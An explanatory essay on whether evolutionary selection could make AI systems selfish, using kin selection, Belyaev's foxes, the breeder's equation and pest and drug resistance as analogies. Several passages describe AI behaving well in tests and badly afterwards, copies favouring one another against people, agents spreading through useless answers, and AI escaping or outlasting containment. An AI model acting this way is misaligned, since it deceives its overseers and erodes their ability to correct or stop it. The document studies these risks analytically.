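In kin selection, a gene for helping relatives spreads because relatives often carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition as rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so a helper that gives up one offspring must enable its sibling to have more than two extra offspring. A person and an AI system have an r of zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough to meet the condition. Because two copies of one program have an r of 1, kin selection among AI systems would favour helping other copies, possibly against people.

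Cooperation can also evolve through reciprocity, in which one party helps another that will return the favour or whose good opinion is worth having. Reciprocity can work between species, but it gives AI systems a reason to help people only while they gain more in return than they give up by helping. Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outlast groups of cheats, has a similar problem if groups made up only of AI systems do better than groups that include people. Hendrycks also considers whether morality and reason might make an intelligent system kind, but does not rely on that possibility.

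Brennan and colleagues note that the independent investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face documented AI agents helping one another at no gain to themselves, along with cases where agents refused to take part or held back. They add that these observations don't establish how the agents acquired the behaviour. Kin selection is one possible source, and training on text by people who help their colleagues is another.

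Selection would not necessarily make AI systems selfish in a way that harms people, because one species can benefit another without altruism, as bees benefit flowers. If people decide which AI systems to copy, systems will spread by pleasing them, and even a lineage that is "selfish" in the biologist's sense would consist of helpful systems. Boudry and Friederich make this point about domesticated animals, noting that a friendly dog's genes are replicators like any others, but this doesn't mean the dog is selfish.

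### Domestication and Belyaev's foxes

Human Progress distinguishes domesticated animals from wild ones by who controls their reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them mate, and feral if they escape and choose their own mates. By this standard, most house cats are only partly domesticated. Breeders usually put down a dog that attacks a person, or at least keep it from having puppies, but fighting breeds exist because some people wanted them.

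Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is thoroughly domesticated in this sense. Companies, regulators and customers press for obedient and helpful systems, and Boudry thinks the resulting systems are sometimes annoyingly cautious and flattering. Some philosophers of biology would still call this natural selection. Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, holds that "artificial selection is just one type of natural selection". If so, Hendrycks is right that natural selection acts on AI, but its direction still depends on the people doing the selecting.

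The best-known test of selection for tameness began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk, in the Soviet Union. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut watched how each fox reacted when a person approached its cage or reached inside, and bred only about the tamest tenth of each generation. By the tenth generation, nearly a fifth of the pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters' hands. After some forty years, most pups did. Floppy ears, curly tails and white patches also became more common, though nobody had chosen the foxes for their looks. Foxes from a separate line that the institute bred for aggression lunge at visitors.

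The experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's argument. Most foxes in each generation were not chosen to breed, yet the process still produced gentle animals because the experimenters selected for gentleness. The line bred for aggression shows how much the result depends on the trait the breeder selects for. The foxes did have a head start toward tameness, since they came from fur-farm stock that had lived in captivity for decades.

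AI developers have a harder task than Belyaev, who selected foxes for tameness alone. Developers want systems that are tame and also more capable every year. A capable AI system might also behave well during a test and badly afterwards, which a fox probably couldn't do.

Domestication can also be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly suited to life without people, but that many have established themselves in the wild. A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them, and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped AI system might likewise start out docile, but how long it stayed docile would depend on which traits helped it spread once people no longer selected them.

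### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Evolvable AI systems are ones that people or machines copy with heritable differences and that undergo selection. Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small ecosystem of this kind. It has produced parasites and parasites of those parasites, though only inside a sandbox.

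They disagree with Boudry and Friederich mainly over how safe the breeder scenario is. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that don't make either harder to control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this selection may erode human control. Boudry replies that a desire to escape doesn't come with ability, and again cites chess programs.

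In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that talk of domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for content that keeps people hooked, and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, and their dogs diverged instead of converging on one selfish type. If a company breeds an AI system to be addictive, he blames the company, as he would a tobacco firm.

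It hardly matters to people harmed by an AI system whether a criminal or blind selection shaped it, but the difference matters a good deal for prevention. A government can fine a company or jail a criminal, but it has nobody to deter once systems spread without anyone choosing them.

The dispute over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about whether it still counts as breeding. Zhang and colleagues described the system in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write an altered version, and tests that version on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. None of the agents reproduces outside this process. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that techniques like this are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because the process also improves the system's own ability to write code. Boudry objects that people chose the benchmarks, one of software bugs to fix and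 one of coding exercises, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring.

Boudry is right that people choose which AI agents to keep, as breeders do with dogs. But people have given up part of the breeder's job, because the agents produce the variation themselves and become better at producing it. This is safe only as long as people can tell good agents from bad ones.

### The breeder's equation

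Animal breeders have a formula for the side effects of selection, and it helps to pin down what the two camps disagree about. Call capability trait 1 and control, meaning how readily people can correct a system or stop it, trait 2. The change in average control over one generation is

Δcontrol = G21β1 + G22β2

The symbols mean the following:

- β1 is the strength of selection for capability, with control held constant.
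- β2 is the strength of selection for control, with capability held constant.
- G22 is the amount of heritable variation in control.
- G21 is the heritable covariance between the traits. It is negative if more capable variants tend to be harder to control.

Take G21 = −0.2, G22 = 0.5 and β1 = 1. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real AI system.

| Selection for control (β2) | Calculation | Change in control |
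| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.2 + 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 + 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 + 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 + 0.3 | +0.1 |

Control falls unless β2, the strength of selection for control, exceeds 0.4. If developers made a real effort to select for control, but only at 0.2, control would still fall. If more intense competition for capability doubled β1, the threshold would double to 0.8.

For milk yield, G21 is close to zero, so a farmer can select for yield alone without losing control. Boudry's example of chess programs implies that G21 is zero for AI too, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect it to be negative. Rinehart, who is optimistic about alignment tools, in effect claims that β2 is large, that is, the market already selects strongly for control. Belyaev made β2 large and left β1 at zero, which is one reason his success doesn't carry over directly to AI.

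The argument about many breeders also fits the equation. Suppose half of all new copies come from companies that select for control with a β2 of 0.6, and half come from users who ignore it, for a β2 of 0. If the copies form one population, the average β2 is 0.3, and control declines. If they form separate lines, as dog breeds do, the companies' line becomes easier to control while the users' line becomes harder. The diversity Boudry describes would then protect the companies' customers but not people harmed by the users' line.

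Poor tests weaken selection in the same way. Suppose developers give a safety test a weight of 0.6, but each unit of real control raises the score by only half a unit. The effective β2 is then 0.3, again below the threshold. If capable systems also scored better because they recognised the test, some of the supposed selection for control would be selection for capability.

The equation assumes that the G values stay fixed over a generation, but engineers can change them. A training method that made capable systems easier to correct would make G21 positive, and selection for capability would then improve control. Engineers can redesign AI more freely than breeders can redesign a cow's biology, which is perhaps the best reason to hope that AI will be easier to domesticate than the equation implies.

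Livestock breeding has known side effects of this kind. *Inhibin-Mediated Regulation of Folliculogenesis and Litter Size in Small Ruminants and Non-Ruminants* warns that selecting only for more eggs can lead to more deaths before birth, so breeders also have to track survival.

### A market that selected for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced such a side effect in AI agents. They gave twenty agents in a simulated market sums to solve with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable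 agents, using a language model to vary the copy's prompt.

In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they paid one unit for every token (a small chunk of text) they wrote, with no penalty for mistakes. A third version removed agents at random to show what the rewriting would do without selection. Each version ran ten times for 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
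| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection for short answers in the token market lowered accuracy, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. Models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across the agents. In the equation's terms, β was zero for accuracy and negative for token use, so accuracy fell because of its covariance with token use. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

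The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory from one round to the next, so they can't have planned this. They still collected payment for useless answers and spread at their customers' expense, which makes the trait selfish in the biologist's sense. This is good evidence for Hendrycks's claim that a harmful trait can arise without anyone intending it.

The experiment also supports Boudry and Friederich, because people ran both markets and the one that fined mistakes produced agents that were right 94 per cent of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues chose traits they already knew to be linked, and tested only one model. The random-removal result, though not statistically significant, suggests that rewriting alone may favour longer and more accurate answers, which makes the collapse in the token market more striking. The experiment didn't measure control, so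 it can't determine the sign of G21.

### The letters of July 2026

Boudry first answered the April paper in essays, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). In July, PNAS published his shorter commentary with a reply by Müller and colleagues. Their strongest point is that tests of an AI system's outward behaviour, or phenotype, can miss rare but catastrophic failures. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to rely on such tests without understanding what goes on inside.

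If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If people then use it ten million times a day, they can expect about ten such failures daily.

Boudry concedes that this carries some risk but says the same was true of all domestication until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing of genetics. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because millions of copies of an AI system share any hidden flaw and may fail together, whereas a flawed dog endangers only the people near it.

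In the letters, Boudry also objected to the April paper's question of whether the world was nearing a "Wuhan moment", arguing that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while people have bred AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant the analogy to show that the routes by which new diseases reach humans had been known and that stricter rules could have constrained them. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which they think makes an ecosystem possible.

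Given the stakes, they want governments to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry counters that precaution can also do harm, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty and doesn't affect how likely AI is to be selfish.

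Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems easier to apply. They want regulators to examine five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting itself
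- whether rewards, benchmarks, sales or evasion of controls select among the variants
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions.

By this list, the Darwin Gödel Machine has heritable code, variation and selection, but people still run the copying process. This description is more informative than calling the system domesticated or nearly feral. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and merged models, much as breeders keep pedigrees. They want developers to rule out systems that acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision.

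### When a developer rejects a variant

Boudry writes that when AI systems appear to deceive people, their developers retrain them and select against the behaviour in later releases. A developer might go further and shelve a new model because it did not reliably stay within the limits people had set in internal tests, even though the developer would presumably lose revenue. Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to withhold a variant that is hard to control in the same way.

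In the equation, such a decision corresponds to a β2 above zero, but not necessarily above the threshold, because a company can reject the worst variant and still release others that are slightly harder to control than their predecessors. The decision also doesn't show that the model is selfish, since a system may exceed its authority by trying too hard to finish the task it was given.

Shelving a model is also a weaker check than putting down a dangerous dog, which ends the dog's line, because the developer can still build the next version from the shelved model's code and training methods. If the developer corrects only the behaviour that the tests caught, the successor may inherit whatever they missed. The decision also doesn't bind rivals, who may or may not hold back a similar model, depending on what they test for and how much they stand to lose by waiting.

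## How pests and pathogens evolve resistance

A company that withdraws an AI model removes one variant from a population. Farmers and doctors remove billions of organisms at once when they spray a field or treat an infection, and the survivors produce the next generation. The resistant bacteria, mosquitoes and malaria parasites that Joy mentioned are some of the best-documented cases of natural selection, because people usually know when a treatment was introduced and when it began to fail.

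### From a rare mutant to a resistant population

Resistance usually spreads in four steps:

1. Copying errors in DNA (mutations) produce a few resistant individuals before anyone applies the treatment.
2. The treatment kills most of the susceptible individuals and fewer of the resistant ones.
3. The survivors reproduce, often with more food and space than before because their competitors are dead, and their offspring inherit the resistance.
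4. The offspring reach new fields or new patients, where the next treatment selects them again.

Suppose a mutation that makes a bacterium resistant occurs once in 100 million cell divisions, and an infection has grown to a billion cells. Growing that large took about a billion divisions, so the expected number of resistant mutants before treatment is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10

The chance that the infection contains no mutant is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The actual number of mutants varies widely around 10, because an early mutation leaves many descendants.

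In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that resistant mutants arise without exposure to the treatment. They grew separate cultures of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and exposed each to a virus that kills it. Many cultures had few or no survivors and some had a great many, as expected if the mutations had occurred by chance while the cultures were growing. If exposure had caused the resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors.

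Now suppose a treatment spares 1 per cent of susceptible organisms and 90 per cent of resistant ones. If p is the resistant share before treatment, the share afterwards is

p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

The odds of resistance are the number of resistant organisms divided by the number of susceptible ones. Each treatment multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.01, which is 90. The table starts with one resistant organism in a million and assumes one treatment per generation.

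| Treatment | Resistant share before | Organisms killed | Resistant share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.009% | 99% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 98% | 42% |
| 4 | 42% | 61% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 11% | 99.98% |

A farmer who judged the treatment by how many pests it killed would have almost no warning, because it works nearly perfectly three times, noticeably worse the fourth time and hardly at all the fifth. The calculation assumes that resistant organisms reproduce as well as others and that no susceptible ones arrive from outside. Both assumptions are often false, which gives people some ways to slow the spread of resistance.

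Doctors can also make resistance less likely to arise by giving two drugs at once. If each requires its own mutation, and the two mutations occur independently, the expected number of cells that resist both is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

This is one doubly resistant cell in every ten million such infections. Doctors have to give the drugs together, because if they give the first drug alone, the 10 resistant cells may survive and grow back to a billion, and about 10 of their descendants will then resist the second drug as well.

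### Genes that pass between bacteria

The two-drug calculation fails if a cell can acquire both kinds of resistance in one event. Bacteria can do this through horizontal gene transfer, in which a cell receives genes from another that is not its parent. In conjugation, one living bacterium touches another and passes it a copy of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. The donor keeps a copy, so a plasmid can spread through a population faster than the bacteria carrying it reproduce. Viruses that infect bacteria also move genes between cells, and some bacteria take up loose DNA from dead cells nearby.

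In the 1950s, Japanese doctors found strains of *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, that resisted four unrelated drugs at once. Researchers there then showed that *E. coli* could pass the whole set of resistance genes to *Shigella* when the two grew together. If one susceptible cell in 100,000 received a plasmid that protected it against both drugs in the earlier example, an infection of a billion cells would contain about 10,000 doubly resistant cells, instead of one such cell in every ten million infections.

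De Lorenzo (2026) notes in *From domination to partnership* that such gene transfers occur even among distantly related species. A harmless gut bacterium that survives a course of antibiotics can therefore supply resistance genes to a dangerous one that arrives years later, so a doctor who knows only how often one pathogen mutates can badly underestimate how soon it will become resistant.

### Insects

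In 1914, the entomologist A. L. Melander asked whether insects could become resistant to sprays. He had found San Jose scale insects, a pest of fruit trees, that survived a sulphur-lime spray strong enough to kill every scale insect at other sites. Many writers cite this as the first case of insecticide resistance. But *Insecticide/acaricide resistance in fleas and ticks infesting dogs and cats* notes that Melander showed only that some populations survived the spray better than others. They may have been able to do so before anyone sprayed them, an ability biologists call tolerance.

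DDT, a cheap and long-lasting insecticide, is a clearer case. Armed forces began using it heavily against bed bugs in barracks in 1942. According to *Insecticide resistance and resistance mechanisms in bed bugs*, the first report that it had failed came in 1947, from a naval station at Pearl Harbor. Researchers had also documented resistant house flies by then. *Insights into garlic (Allium Sativum)'s nutrigenomics-associated fly-repellent potency in cattle*, which reviews alternatives to insecticides, states that resistance has followed each new class of insecticide within 2 to 20 years. By 2002, researchers had counted 543 species of insects, mites and related animals that resisted at least one pesticide somewhere in the world.

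### Weeds

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, went on sale in the 1970s. It kills plants by blocking an enzyme, EPSPS, that they need to make certain amino acids. Researchers found the first resistant weed, ryegrass in an Australian apple orchard, only in 1996. *Overview of glyphosate-resistant weeds worldwide* (2018) notes that US farmers also began planting the first glyphosate-resistant soybean in 1996.

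Hung (2025) explains in *Palmer amaranth's arsenal* that before the new crops, farmers used the herbicide mainly to clear bare ground, because it killed crops too. With resistant crops, they could spray whole fields during the growing season. About ten years later, some populations of Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed that can cut yields by up to 90 per cent, began to evolve resistance.

Some weeds have a mutation that alters the enzyme EPSPS so that glyphosate no longer blocks it. Palmer amaranth makes more of the enzyme than the herbicide can block. In plants that had survived glyphosate, *Analysis of multiple-herbicide resistant Amaranthus palmeri populations from Spain* found no mutation in the region of the EPSPS gene it examined, but counted 13 to 123 copies of the gene. The extra copies sit on rings of DNA that replicate separately from the chromosomes.

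The 2018 overview listed 38 glyphosate-resistant species. *Thirty years of glyphosate-resistant crops and weeds* gives 62. Of these, 38 were first reported in Australia, the United States or Argentina. Counts differ slightly with the method, and *EPSPS target site mechanisms confer glyphosate resistance in Arctotheca calendula* gives 59.

Weeds have evolved resistance to many herbicides besides glyphosate. The *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (Heap, 2026) lists 273 weed species that resist at least one herbicide. Weeds have evolved resistance at 21 of the 31 known sites of action, which are the specific plant processes that herbicides disrupt. New sites are hard to find. When the 2018 overview appeared, the industry had introduced no herbicide with a new site of action for more than 30 years.

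### Malaria parasites

Chloroquine came into wide use against malaria after 1945, and doctors reported resistant parasites near the border of Thailand and Cambodia in 1957. Resistance reached East Africa in the late 1970s. Geneticists later traced most African chloroquine resistance to parasites from Southeast Asia rather than to new mutations in Africa. Parasites resistant to sulfadoxine–pyrimethamine, a common replacement, appeared in Thailand in 1967, the year the drug was introduced there.

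Doctors now treat malaria with a fast-acting artemisinin drug and a longer-lasting partner drug. In the late 2000s, researchers in western Cambodia found parasites that took longer to clear from the blood after artemisinin treatment, and similar parasites have since appeared in East Africa. The combination still usually cures patients if the partner drug works. If the parasites also resist the partner drug, patients are in effect relying on the weakened artemisinin drug alone.

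### Antibiotics

Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the common pathogen *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it (Kennedy and Read, 2017, *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*).

In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to treatment, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a World Health Organization (WHO) announcement that PAHO, its regional office for the Americas, republished. NDTV's *World AMR Awareness Week*, which covers a November 2026 WHO report, repeats this figure and gives the share as about one in three in the South-East Asia and Eastern Mediterranean regions. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the pathogen-antibiotic combinations that WHO monitored, by an average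 of 5 to 15 per cent a year.

These figures come from a large but non-random sample of infections. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million infections, but it tracks trends for only 16 combinations. Knight, in *WHO’s 2025 GLASS Report*, notes that 127 countries had joined the surveillance system by the end of 2024, while 104 supplied resistance data for 2023. Doctors are also more likely to send a sample to a laboratory when a patient is very ill or a first drug has failed, so the resistant share of all infections may be lower than one in six.

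*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance, meaning the patient would have survived the same infection had it been susceptible to drugs. It estimates that 4.71 million deaths were associated with resistance, meaning the patient would have survived without the resistant infection. The larger figure includes the smaller one, though a summary in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) mistakenly presents the larger figure as 4.7 million additional deaths.

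Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2050, and The Straits Times reports a WHO estimate of about 39 million deaths between now and then. But deaths depend on more than the spread of resistance. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80 per cent among people aged 70 or over. Naghavi and colleagues take the decline among children as evidence that preventing infections helps. A child who doesn't catch pneumonia needs no antibiotic for it, even if the bacteria that cause it are resistant.

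### Weeds that came to resemble rice

Farmers who weed by hand select plants by appearance. Barnyard grass, a common weed of rice fields, usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems. In Asia, some strains grow upright and have green stems, so the young plants look much like rice. Farmers pulled up the plants that stood out, and the ones they mistook for rice survived to set seed. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

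Researchers in China and the United States compared the genomes of mimics and ordinary barnyard grass from the Yangtze basin. They found that the mimics descended from ordinary plants about 1,000 years ago, and that selection acted on regions containing genes for plant shape, including one that controls shoot angle. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* links the date to the Song dynasty, when the population was growing fast and a quick-maturing rice allowed two harvests a year. Farmers may have weeded more thoroughly as a result.

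The mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, a co-author of the study, suspects this is because American farmers use machines, so a weed gains little by looking like rice. This is plausible, but a single region is weak evidence, since the mimic may have failed to spread there for other reasons. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* asks whether mimicry has disadvantages for weeds and whether they are losing it now that farmers use herbicides. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* reports that barnyard grasses have also evolved several mutations that protect them against herbicides, so a weed that no longer looks like rice may be no easier to control.

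Hand weeding selected only for what the farmer could see. The mimics came to look like rice in colour and posture but still took light and nutrients from it. More careful weeding would have removed more of them, but it would also have increased the advantage of resembling rice more closely. The farmers would have needed a test that the weeds could not pass just by changing their appearance, such as planting rice in rows and pulling up everything between the rows.

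### Diseases that did not escape

Despite these cases, incomplete control does not always produce resistance. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox and rinderpest, a deadly disease of cattle, without vaccinating every possible host. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and international agencies declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

A vaccination campaign can eliminate a disease without reaching everyone. Suppose each case would infect R₀ others if nobody were immune. If vaccination protects a share v of the population, each case infects R₀(1 − v) others on average, and the disease dies out if that number stays below one. For an R₀ of 5, which is roughly right for smallpox, v must exceed 80 per cent. Smallpox health workers also traced cases and vaccinated the people around them, which let them stop outbreaks where coverage was lower.

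As the number of cases falls, the virus also has fewer chances to mutate. If 1,000 people are infected and each infects 0.5 others on average, another 1,000 cases will follow before the disease dies out (500 + 250 + 125 and so on), making 2,000 in total. Suppose one case in ten million produces a variant that spreads among vaccinated people. The chance that such a variant appears in those 2,000 cases is about 0.02 per cent. The variant would probably spread widely if it arose, but the disease would almost certainly die out first.

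Vaccines have generally lasted much longer than drugs. Kennedy and Read offer two reasons, and the earlier arithmetic helps to explain both.

1. Vaccines usually act before an infection has grown, whereas doctors usually give drugs after symptoms appear. An infection stopped at a million cells has an expected 0.01 resistant mutants, compared with 10 at a billion. It is also less likely to reach another host.
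2. Vaccines usually provoke immune responses against many parts of a pathogen, while a drug typically interferes with one step in its metabolism. Healthy people can have about 100 different antibodies against tetanus toxin after a booster. A variant that avoids one of them still faces the others, much as a bacterium with one mutation still faces the second drug.

The drug zidovudine is good evidence that the timing of treatment matters. HIV routinely evolves resistance to it when infected patients take it alone. But when health workers took it soon after exposure to HIV, before an infection was established, it cut their risk of infection fivefold. The drug and the virus were the same, so timing probably explains much of the difference.

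Laboratory experiments support the second reason. Influenza viruses readily evolve resistance to a single type of antibody in a dish, but much less readily to several types at once. Measles virus and poliovirus can also escape single antibodies in the laboratory, even though the vaccines against them have held up for decades. So these viruses can evolve, but they have no easy way to escape the vaccines.

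Some vaccines have met resistance, and Kennedy and Read argue that each lacked at least one of the two advantages.

| Pathogen | Host | What the vaccine lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marek's disease virus | Chickens | It prevented illness but not infection or transmission |
| *Yersinia ruckeri* | Farmed salmon and trout | One mutation could defeat several immune responses |
| Hepatitis B virus | People | Protection depended almost entirely on a target of nine amino acids |
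| Whooping cough bacterium | People | Newer vaccines may not stop transmission, and they have few targets |
| Pneumococcus | People | One or a few exchanges of genes could replace the coat that the vaccine targets |

The pneumococcus acquired its new coat from a strain the vaccine did not target, so horizontal gene transfer can undermine vaccines as well as drugs. Marek's disease virus could multiply and spread in vaccinated chickens, which gave selection many chances to act. In this respect, a vaccine that only prevents symptoms is closer to a drug.

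The explanation matches these cases well, but Kennedy and Read fitted it to vaccines whose histories they already knew. Developers may also have succeeded mainly against pathogens that are slow to evolve resistance, which would make vaccines look more durable than they are. Kennedy and Read answer that their two features could explain that pattern too. They don't count it as resistance when a strain the vaccine never targeted replaces one it did, though this is still a problem for public health.

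Before any large vaccination campaign had begun, Kennedy and Read proposed in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (2020) using samples from the trials to see how easily the virus might evolve resistance to each vaccine. The Omicron variant, which spread from late 2021, partly evaded antibodies from earlier vaccination and infection. This was unsurprising under their theory, because many of the vaccines used a single viral protein and vaccinated people could still pass on the virus. But infections had also made millions of people immune, so the vaccines were not the only source of selection. Protection against severe illness held up better, and vaccines in general have continued to prevent much disease after resistance appeared.

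Engineered bacteria can escape containment without spreading widely. Biologists have built genetic circuits that kill a bacterium if it leaves its intended surroundings. De Lorenzo puts the escape rate of the best laboratory circuit at about 1 in 100 billion. A litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so about 10 of them would escape. Yet in the few large releases of engineered bacteria so far, the bacteria declined quickly or wild communities absorbed them, with no sign of runaway spread. De Lorenzo favours more releases, and so few cases cannot rule out a rare disaster. Still, an escaped bacterium has to compete with wild bacteria that are already well suited to the soil, whereas a resistant bacterium in a treated patient has just lost most of its competitors.

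### Ways to slow resistance

#### Combinations

Combination therapy has greatly improved treatment for HIV and tuberculosis. It works best when patients take every drug as prescribed, since stopping one selects for resistance to the others. It also depends on resistance to each drug requiring an independent mutation. Plasmids can violate that condition in bacteria, and Hung describes how rearranged DNA rings protect Palmer amaranth against two herbicides at once.

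Designers of engineered bacteria use the same principle when they combine safeguards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, argue that several independent safeguards can lower the escape rate below what a laboratory can detect. They caution that predictions of the exact rate rest on strong assumptions. If one mutation disabled two safeguards, multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly overstate the design's safety.

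#### Rotation and mosaics

In rotation, farmers or doctors stop using a treatment for a while and return to it later. This helps if resistant organisms reproduce less well than susceptible ones when the treatment is absent. Malawi stopped using chloroquine in 1993, and susceptible malaria parasites gradually replaced resistant ones. In a trial there in 2005, chloroquine failed in only one of 80 children.

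The recovery took years because resistance can decline much more slowly than it spreads. If resistant organisms leave 20 per cent fewer offspring than susceptible ones when untreated, the odds of resistance are multiplied by 0.8 each generation. It would then take about 20 untreated generations to undo the single treatment in the earlier example, which multiplied the odds by 90. If resistant organisms leave just as many offspring as susceptible ones, pausing treatment delays the further spread of resistance but doesn't reverse it.

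A mosaic uses different treatments in different places or patients at the same time, so resistance to any one of them helps a pest or pathogen in only part of the population. Sometimes resistance to one drug makes a pathogen more sensitive to another, and a mosaic may then favour susceptible strains. But a trial in eight European intensive care units, published in 2018, found no significant difference in resistance between changing the preferred antibiotic every six weeks and changing it for each successive course of treatment.

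#### Untreated refuges

Farmers can also slow resistance by leaving some land untreated as a refuge, where susceptible insects survive and breed with resistant ones from the treated fields. The table is based on the earlier survival rates and on the assumptions that resistance does not itself reduce survival or reproduction and that the whole population mixes in every generation.

| Share left untreated | Pests killed by the first treatment | Odds of resistance multiply by | Most pests resistant after |
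| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 90 | 4 generations |
| 20% | 79% | 4.4 | 10 generations |
| 50% | About 50% | 1.9 | 22 generations |

A farmer who plants a refuge gives up some pest control now to keep the treatment useful for longer. It is hard to get farmers to do this voluntarily, because the one who plants the refuge bears the crop damage while the neighbours share the benefit.

Refuges work better when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs a copy of the gene from each parent to survive. US regulators relied on this when they required refuges for Bt crops, which produce a protein that kills certain insects. The few resistant moths in the Bt field mostly mate with the many susceptible ones from the refuge, and their offspring inherit only one copy, so they die when they feed on the crop. Cotton growers in Arizona planted refuges, and the pink bollworm, a moth whose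 caterpillars eat cotton seeds, remained susceptible there for years. In India, where few farmers planted refuges, the same species had evolved resistance by about 2010. The two countries also differ in climate and in the cotton they grow, so refuges may not explain the whole difference.

An untreated field can serve as a refuge because resistance brings no advantage there. A field that receives a weak dose cannot, because partly resistant insects survive while susceptible ones die, and later generations can build on that partial resistance. Spraying a whole crop at half strength may therefore do more to breed resistance than spraying half of it at full strength.

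## How far the resistance analogy applies to AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect attempts to control evolving AI to breed resistance, much as a weak dose of insecticide does. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that imperfect containment of an evolving organism undermines itself, because it selects most strongly for the ability to get around it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some AI systems will copy themselves, and the copies will inherit differences that affect how well they spread.
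2. People will try to confine or delete these systems and will miss some of them.
3. The systems they miss will tend to be the ones that are harder to confine or delete.
4. Those systems will produce the next generation, so each round of control will work less well than the last.

*Evolving AI* (2026), a post on the science blog NeuroLogica, draws the stronger conclusion that evolving AI would be essentially impossible to control because every control would become a selective pressure.

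Control will almost certainly be imperfect. But imperfect control doesn't guarantee resistance, since smallpox died out even though the vaccinators missed people.

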